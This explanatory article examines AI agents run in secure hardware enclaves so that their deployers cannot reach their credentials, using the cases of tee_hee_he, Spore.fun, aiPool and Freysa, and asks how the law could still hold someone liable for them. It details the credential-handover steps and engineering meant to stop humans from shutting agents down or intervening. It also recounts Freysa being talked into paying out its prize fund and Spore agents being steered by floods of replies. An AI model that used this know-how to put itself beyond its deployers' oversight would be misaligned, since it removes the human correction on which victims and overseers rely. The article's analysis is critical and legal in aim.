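# AI agents locked away from their own deployers by secure hardware, and whether the law can still reach them

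## Enclaves, keys and the argument from ownerlessness

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, for instance by posting on social media or sending money. The person or group that launches an agent is its deployer. Deployers ordinarily keep the agent's credentials (the passwords, access tokens and private keys that control its accounts), so they can intervene at any time. In 2024 and 2025, several groups of programmers tried to give up that power. They ran agents inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a processor that runs a program so that the machine's owner and operator cannot read or alter it. The credentials stayed inside the enclave, where the programmers could not get them.

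The result is a lock-out, in which the deployer cannot obtain or use the agent's credentials. The builders wanted to prove that no human was writing the agent's posts or spending its money. But when a machine does harm, courts usually look for a person who owns or runs it. If an agent defrauds somebody and no human can open its wallet, it is not obvious whom the victim should sue, or what good suing would do.

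### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by putting it inside a loop. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build and study such agents, describes this loop as four steps: plan, reason, act, observe. The program sends the model a description of the situation, and the model returns text that amounts to an instruction, such as "post this message" or "send this sum to that address". The program carries out the instruction, supplying the password or other credential itself so that the model never needs to see it. The program then stores the outcome in a memory file and starts again.

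An agent has a model, a loop, a memory and some accounts. Nous Research, an AI company whose staff built an early locked agent with members of the crypto groups Teleport and Flashbots, points out that a human developer can normally interfere with all of these. The developer can edit the memory, rewrite the loop, swap the model, or log in and post. Most agents rent their model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and as Hu and colleagues note, whoever pays for those calls can end the agent by stopping payment. The model company can also end it by banning the account. An agent running on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, does not depend on a model company, but it still needs a computer.

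### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the agent that made the problem famous, was not locked away from its deployer. Andy Ayrey built it by fine-tuning Llama 70B, an open-weight model, on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. It began posting on X in mid-2024, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. After it posted repeatedly about a crude internet meme, a stranger created GOAT, a cryptocurrency token on the same theme, and admirers sent tokens to the bot's wallet. The bot's holdings rose above a million dollars, according to CIP's interview with Ayrey, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

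Accounts differ on how much of this the bot did by itself. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call it an autonomous chatbot that generates its content independently. Hu and colleagues write that it independently managed its own crypto wallet. But Ayrey said in October 2024 that he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity, as The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reported, though he insisted that the bot wrote all its own tweets. He told CIP that he selected among branches of the model's output and picked out the salient parts. In Blake Dodge's 2025 profile for the online publication Pirate Wires, he also mentioned things that he does not let Truth Terminal tweet. When the bot supposedly registered a web domain, the attempt went through Ayrey's two-factor login, and a person had to sort out a fault with the registrar, according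 to Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website*.

Ayrey's statements can all be true together. A person who picks among a model's drafts has not written any of them, but he has considerable influence over what gets published, and the account's followers could not tell how much.

On October 20, 2024, Truth Terminal misspelled the word "groups". Followers reasoned that an AI does not make typos, so a human must have written the post. Holders of GOAT began to sell, and the token fell by nearly 60%, losing more than $150 million in market value. The reasoning was poor, since a model that continues whatever text is in front of it can be expected to pick up bad spelling, and Ayrey replied that the bot's spelling gets worse the longer it reads Twitter. But the traders had little better evidence, because Ayrey could post from the account and a message he typed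 would have looked exactly like one from the model. Outside analysts were also unsure who had created the wallet, and the newsletter amistrongeryet could only "presume" that it was Ayrey.

Nous Research named this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. A deployer's good character does not solve it, because nobody can check whether someone who has seen a password has kept a promise to forget it. The builders proposed that the deployer should never see the password, and that strangers should be able to verify this.

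### What an enclave protects

On an ordinary rented server, the hosting company can read whatever a program holds in memory, including passwords. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains how an enclave changes this. The data stays encrypted in the machine's memory. The processor decrypts it with a key specific to that program, works on it in isolation from all other software, and encrypts it again before writing it back. The hosting company's operating system can read only the encrypted version. Some enclaves hold a small piece of a program, while others, such as Intel's TDX, hold an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so a programmer can move an existing agent inside without rewriting it.

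This protects the program's secrets and stops outsiders from changing the program while it runs, but whoever operates the server can still shut down the enclave by turning the server off. The protection also does not extend to anything outside the enclave. If the agent calls a model on another company's computers, that company could in principle change the answers. An enclave will also run a badly written program, or one designed to deceive, just as reliably as a good one. The isolation depends on the chip. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observes in *Confidential computing* (2025) that a user who no longer has to trust the cloud provider has to trust the hardware supplier instead, and makers of these chips do not promise that they will withstand a physical attack.

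### How a stranger can check

An enclave alone would not have settled the dispute over Truth Terminal, since followers could not have looked inside it either. They would also have needed remote attestation, a certificate that shows which program is running in a genuine enclave and is signed with keys that trace back to the chip maker.

The check starts with published source code. If the builders have set up a reproducible build, anyone who compiles that code gets an identical file. A hash function then turns the file into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the program produces a different string. When the enclave starts, the machine computes a hash, called the measurement, of the program and settings it has loaded. *Dstack* (2025) describes a widely used way of doing this for whole virtual machines, in which each component measures the next as the machine starts up: first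 the core of the operating system, then the file system, then the application. A change to any of these layers alters the recorded measurements.

The processor puts the measurement and details of its hardware and firmware into a report, then signs the report with a key protected by the hardware. The chip maker has signed that key. Anyone who receives the report can confirm that the signatures lead back to the chip maker, that the firmware has no known security flaws, and that the measurement matches the hash of the published code.

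The stranger now knows that some enclave is running the published program, but not which account the program controls. The program can identify the account in a field of the report that it fills in itself. Nous Research describes putting the name of the agent's X account in this field, and writing the program so that it could produce such a report only after changing the account's password. A program can also put the public half of a wallet key there.

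If Truth Terminal had run like this, its followers could have answered the question about the typo by reading the code. A hidden function that let Ayrey submit his own posts would have appeared in the source. If he had deleted it only from the published copy, the hashes would not have matched.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the strength of attestation evidence depends on the design of the enclave, an up-to-date list of approved software and the chip maker's signing system. ANSSI warns that cloud companies often insert their own start-up code into the protected machine, and that the attestation report may not measure every layer. Somebody also has to read the source code, and a matching hash does not show whether the program is safe. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of how organisations manage the identities of AI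 systems, similarly notes that verifying an agent's hardware does not establish what the agent is authorised to do or which tools it can use.

### Wallets and accounts

Locking a deployer out of a crypto wallet is much easier than locking one out of a social-media account, because the two are controlled differently.

A wallet is controlled with a private key, which is a very large random number. To move money, the holder uses the key to sign a transaction. The computers that maintain the blockchain, the shared ledger recording who holds what, accept a payment from the wallet if the signature is valid. They do not check anyone's identity, and no office can replace a lost key. Anyone with a copy of the key can move the money, so exclusive control means having the only copy. If the program generates the key inside the enclave and never sends it anywhere else, nobody outside the enclave, including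 the deployer, can move the money.

This also makes accidents permanent. Shared wallets require several keys to approve a payment, and the law firm Walkers (2025) warns that the assets may become permanently inaccessible if the participants lose too many keys. An enclave that holds the only key to a wallet creates the same risk with a single machine. If the machine fails and there is no backup, nobody can spend the money, although it remains publicly visible on the ledger.

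An X account, by contrast, is an entry in a company's database, and the password is only one way to get into it. Anyone who controls the linked email address can request a reset, and a linked phone number may serve the same purpose. A browser that logged in last week may still have an open session. The platform also issues access tokens, strings of characters that let outside apps read or post without the password. An app that received a token before the deployer gave up the account might go on posting afterwards. A deployer's claim to be locked out is not very credible until the deployer has closed all of these routes and shown that they are closed. The makers of tee_hee_he, the agent that Nous Research helped to build in 2024, therefore needed an elaborate handover for its X account and hardly any procedure for its wallet.

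Even a perfect handover transfers only the credentials. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, calls it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets the agent pay for things without human approval, but the agent's operators may still be able to shut down the model or the servers it relies on.

### A fraud, and an argument

In an invented case, Nora Kemp launches an agent named Magpie on a rented server. Magpie runs in an enclave, and Kemp has no copy of its wallet key or its X password. Magpie offers on X to sell a trader some tokens. The trader pays $60,000 and receives nothing. Magpie's wallet now holds $50,000 in ether and $40,000 in a stablecoin. Ether is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and no company issues it. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and promises to redeem for dollars. Everyone knows that Kemp launched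 Magpie. The trader wants the $60,000 back, and neither holding would cover it alone.

A pessimist might tell the trader to give up, on the following grounds:

1. The hardware excludes every human, Kemp included.
2. Whoever is excluded is not an owner.
3. Legal remedies run through an owner, who can pay compensation or obey a court's order.
4. Nothing else reaches the agent.

If all four hold, Magpie is ownerless, meaning that it has no legal owner, and the trader has no remedy.

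This argument is reconstructed from claims that appear separately in builders' and scholars' writing about locked agents, and some of these writers would reject the conclusion. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, come closest to the claim about exclusion. They discuss Spore.fun, a platform on which agents create further agents, and write that even a deployer cannot unilaterally control or terminate an agent there after launch. They call this condition sovereignty, which the earlier interview study had distinguished from autonomy. An autonomous agent acts without continuous supervision, though someone may still be able to take over, whereas nobody can override a sovereign agent's decisions.

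In its post, Nous Research states the step from exclusion to ownership most clearly, writing that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". On that view, Magpie's wallet belongs to Magpie because Magpie's enclave keeps everyone else out. But the quoted sentence is about accounts and wallets, and the pessimist needs it to cover the agent as well. It also defines ownership by practical control, which a court need not accept.

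Hu and Rong again come closest to supporting the claim that remedies then run out. They argue that responsibility for such agents spreads across designers, infrastructure providers, the people who govern the underlying protocols and those who take part in the agents' economy, until the usual forms of oversight stop working. But they also hold that agents resist intervention to different degrees, depending on the systems they run on. Their position is therefore more cautious than the pessimist's, which requires exclusion to be total.

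Even if Kemp owns Magpie, her lack of a key could hurt the trader, because a court might order her to return the ether and she couldn't sign the transaction. She could still pay the $60,000 from her savings, if the law holds her liable and she has that much. The pessimist also has to account for the other companies involved, since one issues the stablecoin, another rents out the server, and X can suspend the account.

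## How tee_hee_he was given accounts its makers could not enter

Kemp's Magpie is invented, but the pessimist's first premise, that the hardware excludes every human, has been tested in practice. On October 29, 2024, programmers from Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the crypto group Flashbots, released an agent called tee_hee_he on X. It ran in an Intel TDX enclave, had its own X account and Ethereum wallet, and posted every thirty minutes. *TEE Meme Coin Community*, a guide from Phala, whose Dstack software ran the enclave, describes it as the first AI agent of its kind.

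*Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), the notes that accompany Nous Research and Teleport's code, defines exclusive control by three requirements. The agent must have sole access to its accounts, outsiders must be able to verify that no human intervenes, and the transfer of control must be technically irreversible. tee_hee_he never met the last requirement, because its makers built in a way to take the X account back.

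### Lending a password without revealing it

The idea of keeping a password in an enclave was at least six years old. *DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider et al., 2018) used it to let one person lend an account to another without revealing the password. In one example, a conference organiser wants an assistant to answer questions from attendees. She sends an enclave her email password and a set of rules, which let the assistant read and reply to messages about the conference but not see other messages or delete anything. The assistant sends his commands to the enclave, which passes on to the email service only those the rules allow. The researchers built versions for email, PayPal, card payments and ordinary websites, and ran them on commercial services such as Gmail with real users' passwords.

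A credential that people can use only as the enclave's program allows is said to be encumbered. The email company does not have to agree to the arrangement or even know about it. Matetic and colleagues point out that people could therefore use such a system to break a service's terms of use. The makers of tee_hee_he likewise needed no help from X. But DelegaTEE locked out only the assistant, since the organiser still knew her password and could change it at any time.

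Teleport also used an enclave for a magic show. *TEE-enabled Social Games* (Sun, MacArthur and colleagues) describes a livestreamed performance starring Bobu, a cartoon character whose use is put to a vote of token holders. Audience volunteers agreed to let the show post one tweet from each of their X accounts. X offers no permission that narrow. An app allowed to post once can also post again, or follow and unfollow people, until the user revokes its access token. The builders therefore kept the access tokens in an enclave, and a program on a blockchain counted the posts so nobody could use an access token twice. Sun and colleagues call this partial encumbrance, because the enclave had sole use of the access token while the volunteer still owned the account. They thought this was enough for a magic show, but wrote that they might consider full encumbrance where more was at stake.

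They also explain why they needed special hardware. A computer has to hold the account's credential to post on X. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data, could not have stopped that computer's owner from stealing the credential. Splitting the credential among several computers would help only if their owners did not conspire. Andrew Miller, a co-author of DelegaTEE, also worked on the magic show, so the technique reached Teleport fairly directly.

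### The handover

tee_hee_he's makers had to lock themselves out of its accounts. They had supplied the email account and knew its original password, so the program had to make sure nothing they knew would still let them in.

The email account was the weak point because anyone who could read its messages could reset the X password. Nous Research considered running a mail server inside the enclave, but the makers chose an outside mailbox that nobody could recover after losing the password. They picked the provider Cock.li because it allows accounts with no recovery address and lets a program change the password easily.

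The handover then went as follows:

1. The program started a web browser inside the enclave and asked the makers for the email address and password. It checked that the mailbox had no recovery option, then replaced the password with one it had generated itself. The makers could no longer log in to read the mail.
2. It logged in to X and replaced that password too, so any copy the makers had stopped working.
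3. It linked the X account to the mailbox it had just locked. Reset emails would now go where the makers could not read them. It also deleted any linked phone number, the other possible route to a reset.
4. It disconnected all outside apps and ended every open session, so that neither an old access token nor a browser that was still logged in would work any more.
5. It obtained a new access token for itself, with permission to read, post and send direct messages. The program could have kept using the browser, but the makers expected a token to be simpler and less likely to trigger X's checks for unusual activity.

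The program had to secure the mailbox before relying on it. Otherwise, the makers could have waited for the handover to finish, requested a password reset and read the email.

These steps shut out the makers more thoroughly than they shut out everybody else. Whoever runs Cock.li could presumably get into the mailbox and use it to reset the X password. A mail server inside the enclave would have avoided this, but then the holder of the server's domain name could have redirected its mail. X can suspend the account or give it to somebody else without a password. The makers also don't describe checking for a forwarding rule that could have sent copies of reset emails to another address, so an auditor would want to look for that check in the code.

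The makers did not have to hand over the wallet, because the program had generated the key and no person had ever held a copy. Nous Research notes that this suggests a much easier way to prove who wrote a post. The agent could sign each post with its wallet key, and followers could ignore any without a valid signature. The makers could then have kept the X password but could not have forged a signed post, although they could still have deleted genuine ones.

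Keys are so easy to encumber that some cryptographers regard encumbrance as a threat. About five weeks after tee_hee_he's launch, *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presented a wallet platform designed to show that cryptocurrency rests on a fragile basic assumption, that some individual or organisation controls each private key. Other researchers are working on a countermeasure called a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that a person knows a secret outright and is not merely using it through an enclave. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) proposes a version that requires a lot of memory throughout the computation, which makes it harder to cheat with an enclave. A service that demanded such a proof might be able to turn away wallets like tee_hee_he's.

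### Checking the attestation

Nous Research lists four important fields in tee_hee_he's attestation certificate.

| Field | What it contains | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | A hash of the virtual machine's image and starting settings | Whether the machine started from the published image |
| User report data | Data supplied by the program, here the name of the X account | Which account the program took over |
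| Hardware configuration | The state of the machine's firmware | Whether the firmware is a version known to be secure |
| Signature chain | Signatures that lead back to Intel's public key | Whether a genuine Intel chip produced the certificate |

The account name is supposed to prove that the handover happened. But the makers write that the program generated the certificate immediately after resetting the account's password. Taken literally, this means the certificate was generated before the program removed the phone number, apps and sessions. A reader would then have to infer from the code that the program went on to remove them.

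Phala's published instructions for checking the certificate use four more values, called registers, which record what the machine loaded as it started. The first three cover the core of the operating system and its initial files. The fourth covers everything else, including a settings file that names the agent's program. In the certificate that Phala decoded, the second and third registers contained only zeros. A register starts at zero and changes whenever the machine records something in it, so the machine had recorded nothing in these two, and Phala does not explain why.

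The settings file was harder to check. Anyone with the file could hash it and compare the result with the certificate, but the makers could not publish it because it also contained API keys, the passwords a program uses to access outside services. Phala got around this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a file with the right hash contains the line naming the agent's program, without revealing the rest of the file. A reader of the source code could therefore learn which settings the program used but not their values. Because files of this type can start several programs, the proof also does not rule out a second program running beside the agent.

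Nous Research slightly overstated the case when it wrote that anybody could download the code and reproduce the measurement. Phala acknowledged that outsiders could not yet build an exact copy of the base system from its source. It also encouraged builders to make their agents' packages fully reproducible in future, which suggests that tee_hee_he's package was not. A sceptic could download the finished package and inspect it, but could not verify it by compiling the source and comparing hashes.

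Few followers are likely to have checked any of this before they acted on it. The makers introduced the agent on X at 4:11 p.m. Pacific time. By 4:45, a stranger had created a token called $TEE, which at one point reached a notional value of $45 million. The makers released all the code at 7:19. Phala assured readers that neither the agent nor its developers had anything to do with the token, and that the attestation made this easy to verify. The code might show that the agent had no function for creating tokens, but the attestation could not show that the developers were uninvolved, because any of them could have created the token from a different wallet. The makers denied any connection and may well have been telling the truth.

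The certificate would also be of limited use to somebody with a complaint. Matetic and colleagues observed in 2018 that attestation identifies the program but not who controls the machine. A person cheated by tee_hee_he could have confirmed exactly which code was responsible and still not have known whom to ask to switch it off.

### After seven days

The lock on the X account was temporary. Nous Research explains that seven days after launch, the program would print the account credentials in its debug log, where the human administrator could read them and then take the account back or pass it to a new AI agent. This was a sensible precaution in case the experiment went wrong, but it conflicts with the makers' requirement that the transfer be irreversible and with the statement elsewhere in their post that the deployer never has access to the credentials.

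The seven-day recovery period ended on November 5, 2024. It is unclear whether the makers used the password after that. They were still updating the code on November 7. Nous Research and Teleport still listed the agent as live and the recovery period as a security feature, but did not say whether anyone had recovered the account.

Once the seven days were up, the published program gave the administrator the password. Even if nobody ever opened the log, a follower could not have known that, or whether a post from the following week came from the agent or a person. The October certificate would still have had the same hashes and valid signatures. Only someone who had read the code or the makers' post would have known that it no longer proved the agent's exclusive control.

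The makers describe the release as covering the account credentials but do not mention the wallet key. If the key was not included, they could have regained the X account but could not have accessed the ether. If Magpie had worked this way, Kemp could have deleted the fraudulent offer after a week but could not have refunded the trader from Magpie's wallet.

Even during the first week, the makers could silence the agent. The virtual machine had no remote login, so they could not inspect or change anything in it, but it ran on a single computer, and Nous Research acknowledged that they could "simply pull the power plug". They could presumably also cancel the API keys, since they had put them in the settings file. Nous Research and Teleport say such an agent also needs an X developer account, and at the magic show Sun and colleagues had worried that the holder of the developer account could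 disrupt the performance by revoking access.

The protection against others speaking for the agent also had a gap, because the language model did not run in the enclave. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to models run by many companies, and Nous Research said openly that it was trusting OpenRouter to pass them on faithfully. If someone at OpenRouter or at the model's host had typed a reply by hand, the program would have posted it, and the certificate would still have been valid. Builders can close this gap by running the model in an enclave too. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites work on doing so from as early as 2018.

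### Puppets

In their announcement, the makers wrote that an AI without an attestation proving that it exclusively owns its accounts is "not an agent" but a sophisticated puppet.

The makers' rule that an agent without an attestation is a puppet confuses what is true of an agent with what its followers can verify. Suppose Ayrey had given Truth Terminal complete freedom and never touched its drafts. It would still have lacked an attestation, so it would have counted as a puppet even though nobody was controlling it. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that, without an attestation, outsiders cannot tell whether someone is controlling an agent. That was the actual problem on the day of the typo, and tee_hee_he's design solved much of it for one week.

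The rule also fails in the other direction, because an agent can have a perfect attestation and still do exactly what its makers want. The attestation is evidence that no human can post as the agent, but humans may still have shaped the agent beforehand. Before the launch, people decided which model tee_hee_he would use, what it would store in memory and how often it would post. They could have instructed it to praise a certain token every half hour, and the enclave would have protected that instruction from interference, even if the makers later tried to remove it. A careful reader might have found such an instruction in the source code, unless it was in the part of the settings file that the makers kept secret.

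People can also influence an agent while it runs. tee_hee_he had permission to read X as well as post there. If its program passed other users' replies to the model, anyone could have tried to steer it by replying, including its makers from an account of their own. The enclave cannot distinguish such attempts from ordinary conversation.

It is unclear which software shaped the agent's behaviour. Some later papers state that tee_hee_he used Eliza, a popular open-source framework for building agents, but neither the original announcement nor the notes by Nous Research and Teleport mention it. Eliza can't be ruled out just because it is written in TypeScript and the repository containing those notes is mainly in Rust, since the notes name another repository, nousflash, as the main one. The confusion may have started when the developer known as Shaw, who created Eliza, reposted the idea a few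 hours after the agent appeared.

This distinction matters to the trader whom Magpie defrauded. If Kemp wrote the instructions that led Magpie to offer tokens it would never deliver, the lock-out is a poor excuse, because it shows only that she did not post the offer herself.

### Property

The makers also claim that true property is whatever one can independently defend. They compare the agent's model, memory and loop to a body, and its accounts to belongings. The body can be visible as long as nobody can tamper with it, but the belongings must also be secret, since anyone who learns an account's password can use the account. This is a reasonable description of what the software needs.

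This definition of property does not even give the makers the result they want. tee_hee_he could not defend its X account against X, which could have suspended it at any moment, or against the administrator once the seven days were over, so under this definition the account was never the agent's property. The wallet passes more easily, since nobody without the key could spend the ether. But the agent did not defend the wallet independently. It relied on Intel's chip and somebody else's electricity, and the makers could have deprived it of the money by switching off the computer, though they would not have gained any themselves.

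The definition also has odd results for humans. A thief who hides a stolen painting well enough would become its owner, and a person who forgets the password to her wallet would no longer own what is in it.

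## Agents that fund themselves, and why builders give up control

tee_hee_he's wallet did not free it from its makers, who could still unplug the computer it ran on. On December 25, 2024, about two months after its release, Marvin Tong and the team at Phala launched Spore.fun, a platform whose agents would rent their own computers. An agent that pays its own bills does not need a deployer to pay them, so the deployer can't end it just by closing an account.

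Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied Spore.fun as an experiment in artificial life, a field in which researchers try to breed programs that keep evolving. In older experiments such as Tierra and Avida, programs copied themselves inside a closed simulation, developed new tricks for a while and then stagnated. Spore.fun exposed its agents to real social media and traders, in the hope that an unpredictable environment would keep them changing.

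### Life and death on Spore.fun

An agent started with the launch of a token on Pump.fun, a site on the Solana blockchain where anyone can create a cryptocurrency. The agent generated its own X password inside the enclave and began posting to attract buyers. Money from the launch went into the agent's treasury, which it used to pay Phala for the enclave.

The agent could reproduce once its token reached a fully diluted valuation of $500,000. This valuation is the latest price multiplied by the total number of tokens, so with a billion tokens, a price of $0.0005 each would be enough. Buyers could have paid far less than $500,000 in total, and the agent could not have raised that much by selling tokens, because heavy selling would have pushed the price down. If an agent stayed below the threshold for too long (Hu and Rong give 14 days as an example), the program shut it down and moved its remaining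 money into a communal treasury.

An agent reproduced by copying its settings, which Hu and Rong call its genome, and randomly changing some of them, such as how often it posted. The program then created a wallet and a token for the child. The project's rule was that only AI may create AI, but people had plenty of influence. They built the first agent, and all the agents used the same language model. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that holders of a parent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children, so anyone with enough money could buy influence over them.

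Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,232 posts by the original agent, nearly all replies to other accounts. They also traced launches and payments on Solana and held two hour-long interviews with core developers. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six members, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By May 18, 2025, all thirteen descendants were dead. The original agent was still running, with a token valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet.

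That balance shows that the agent could afford to keep running, but not that its income covered its costs. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count an agent as self-funding only if its expected revenue over some period covers its costs, which include model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Hu and Rong report neither the survivor's income nor its costs. If it spent, say, $1,000 a month, $114,072 would last more than nine years without any income, provided the money kept its value. A lucky launch can therefore keep an agent running for a long time even if it isn't a viable business.

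The case study ends in May 2025, and Hu and Rong give no later balance for the survivor in their 2026 paper. In that paper they rank Spore.fun as close to maximally sovereign, which is hard to reconcile with the developers' kill switch they mention in the case study.

Other evidence that agents can support themselves is limited. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but they wrote in April 2026 that there was still little evidence of agents surviving economically over long periods. In *OpenLife* (2026), a later experiment with agents that had to support themselves, platforms blocked some of the agents' ways of earning money, and readers at one point dismissed their posts as "slop". The agents responded by posting less and trying to build relationships. They also had trouble telling autonomous agents from people pasting in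 a model's output, much as Truth Terminal's followers had.

### Snipers and patches

Spore.fun's agents had a more immediate problem with traders' bots, known as snipers. A parent agent had to fund its child's launch from a wallet that anyone could watch on the blockchain, so snipers waited for the launch and bought the new token in the same block. On Pump.fun the price rises as people buy, so the snipers got the cheapest tokens and ordinary buyers found little worth having.

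Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out Generation 1 in this way. They must be numbering the generations differently here, because the original agent survived and elsewhere they count Adam and Eve as Generation 2. They may mean the first attempts to launch children.

The developers hurriedly wrote a patch that spread the money across seven candidate launches and kept the one with the least sniping. Legitimate buyers also lost out, and complained. A second patch launched candidates in several phases, monitored who bought them, abandoned any that looked suspicious, and published the token's address only once the buying looked natural.

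Hu and Rong compare this to an evolutionary arms race between predators and prey, but people wrote the agents' defences. They concede that such help makes the evolution less open-ended. This help also raises a doubt about the lock-out, because Hu and Rong do not explain how the patches reached the agents. Somebody must have been able to change the agents' program, or another program they relied on to launch children. If that person could also change how an agent spent its money, keeping the key in an enclave would have been little protection.

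In a separate interview study by Hu and colleagues, one developer who had worked on Spore.fun said the developer's key management system could put updates under the control of a single key, a group of key holders or a vote on the blockchain. A depositor would want to know which applied, because with a single key, one person might be able to replace the honest program with a dishonest one. Hu and Rong say that Spore.fun's wallet keys stayed in the enclaves, but they do not report examining an attestation for any of these agents.

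The enclaves did not protect the agents from persuasion either. The agents stored every reply they received, and pranksters found they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it often enough. The same developer recalled people flooding an agent's feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own.

Hu and Rong give more weight to a disagreement between Adam and Eve. The two had identical code, but Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its descendants, while Eve welcomed a developer's offer to let the community help design hers. Hu and Rong attribute the split to two weeks of different experiences. That is possible, but language models can give different answers to the same question, and two agents are too few to rule out chance. Tong then set different rules for the two families. Adam's descendants would launch quickly and without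 protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept human proposals and follow the rules of another project, aiPool.

### aiPool and Freysa

aiPool had opened the day before Spore.fun. It was a presale, in which people pay for a token before it exists. Presales give founders an easy opportunity to disappear with the money, which crypto traders call a rug pull. A trader known as Skely, a member of the crypto group ai16zdao, proposed to prevent this by having buyers send their money to an agent. The presale took in more than 10,000 SOL, Solana's currency, in under two hours, and ChainCatcher's *A tweet received 35,000 SOL* (2024) put the eventual total at 35,000.

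The agent's program generated the wallet key inside an enclave from Phala. According to the launch post, translated in Coinlive's *AI agents solve the token pre-sale problem*, buyers could send between 1 and 10 SOL. The agent would use the money to open a trading pool, which it would own, and would send the buyers their tokens. Skely asked, "How do you know I won't hurt you?" and answered that the AI could prove it held the private keys.

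A proof that could be produced may not have been published, and buyers who paid in the first two hours had little time to check one. They also needed to know that the agent would send them their tokens, because a locked key prevents Skely from taking the SOL, but a badly written agent could still keep both the SOL and the tokens.

Freysa began as a game in November 2024. Its makers gave the agent a prize fund, told it never to pay the money out, and charged the public to try to persuade it otherwise. The first message cost $10, and the price rose 0.78% with each message, up to a limit of $4,500. The prize fund received 70% of the fees. After 481 failed attempts, a player told the agent that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, then offered to donate $100. Freysa called the function and paid out the whole fund, as reported in The Block's *Human player outwits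 Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024).

It is less clear who could have moved the money during the first game. Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the project's public code, describes a contract on the Base blockchain that paid out based on the model's decision, and mentions no enclave. It also says the project had published only part of the code. The players could see the fund on the blockchain, but without an attestation they could not check whether anyone was tampering with the model's replies.

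By early 2025, Freysa's keys were in enclaves rented from Amazon, according to onchainlu's newsletter post *Freysa*. Each change to the program needed a minimum number of votes from a committee. The old enclave then checked the new one's attestation before passing on its memory, and the new enclave generated fresh keys. No single person could take the money, but enough committee members acting together could presumably approve a program that gave it to them. They would have had to do this openly, because the code was public.

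Freysa's code repository *nitriding-agent* has instructions for rebuilding an agent's program and comparing its hash with the one in Amazon's attestation. Anyone who does this has to trust Amazon, which both runs the machine and signs the certificate. The repository also lets a designated operator change some of the agent's settings after launch and keep their values hidden. In its example, these settings include the key used to pay for the language model. onchainlu observes that Freysa still relied on humans to fund such keys.

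### A promise the founder cannot break

Builders give up control of their agents largely because keeping it frightens customers away. An honest founder who asks strangers for money cannot easily prove she is honest, since a thief would make the same promises. Theft also becomes more tempting as deposits grow, and the depositors may not know her real name or which country's courts to use. If she locks herself out of the agent, they no longer have to judge her character. A thief has little reason to really lock himself out, because he could then no longer steal the deposits.

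Economists call this a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because the person making it has made breaking it impossible or unprofitable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes an enclave as a replacement for a promise to run certain code exactly as written. Some companies that assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum already use enclaves to show customers that they follow their announced rules. The enclave also gives the founder some protection, because nobody can steal a key from her laptop or threaten her until she hands it over. If money goes missing, the depositors have less reason to accuse her.

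As the survey acknowledges, depositors must still trust the chip and its maker, so the lock-out does not eliminate the risk of theft. It may still lower that risk enough to change what people are willing to pay.

Suppose Kemp had set up Magpie as an investment fund. A share will pay $110 in a year, or nothing if somebody steals the money. A depositor who cares only about the average outcome will pay up to $110 multiplied by the chance that nobody steals the money, which is $88 if the chance of theft is 20% and $104.50 if it is 5%. If Kemp charges $100 a share, she loses every such depositor who puts the chance of theft above about 9%.

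The agent might also lose the depositor's money by mistake. If Kemp keeps the key, she can step in when Magpie is about to make a mistake, which leaves, say, a 2% chance of a ruinous error. If she locks herself out, nobody can step in, so the chance is higher, perhaps 8%. The depositor's expected payout is now $110 times the chance of no theft times the chance of no ruinous error.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of ruinous error | Most a depositor would pay |
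|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp keeps the key, and the depositor distrusts her | 20% | 2% | $86 |
| Kemp keeps the key, and the depositor trusts her | 3% | 2% | $105 |
| Kemp locks herself out | 1% | 8% | $100 |
| Kemp locks herself out, and Magpie is less reliable | 1% | 15% | $93 |

With these invented numbers, locking herself out raises the price Kemp can charge a suspicious depositor from $86 to $100, but lowers the price she can charge a trusting one from $105 to $100. The lock-out is an improvement for the suspicious depositor as long as the chance of a ruinous error stays below about 21%, and for the trusting one as long as it stays below about 4%. The commitment is therefore worth most to a founder whom nobody has reason to trust, such as a pseudonymous trader running a presale, and much less to a well-known bank.

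The example treats theft and error as separate risks, but Freysa's loss had elements of both, since a stranger got the money by causing the agent to make a mistake. Even with a lock-out, anyone, including the founder, may still be able to take money this way.

### What the builders wanted

The best evidence about builders' motives comes from Hu and colleagues, who interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying decentralised agents. They recruited participants by emailing known developers and asking for referrals, and each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. They also analysed ten public recordings of talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit. The speakers included Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

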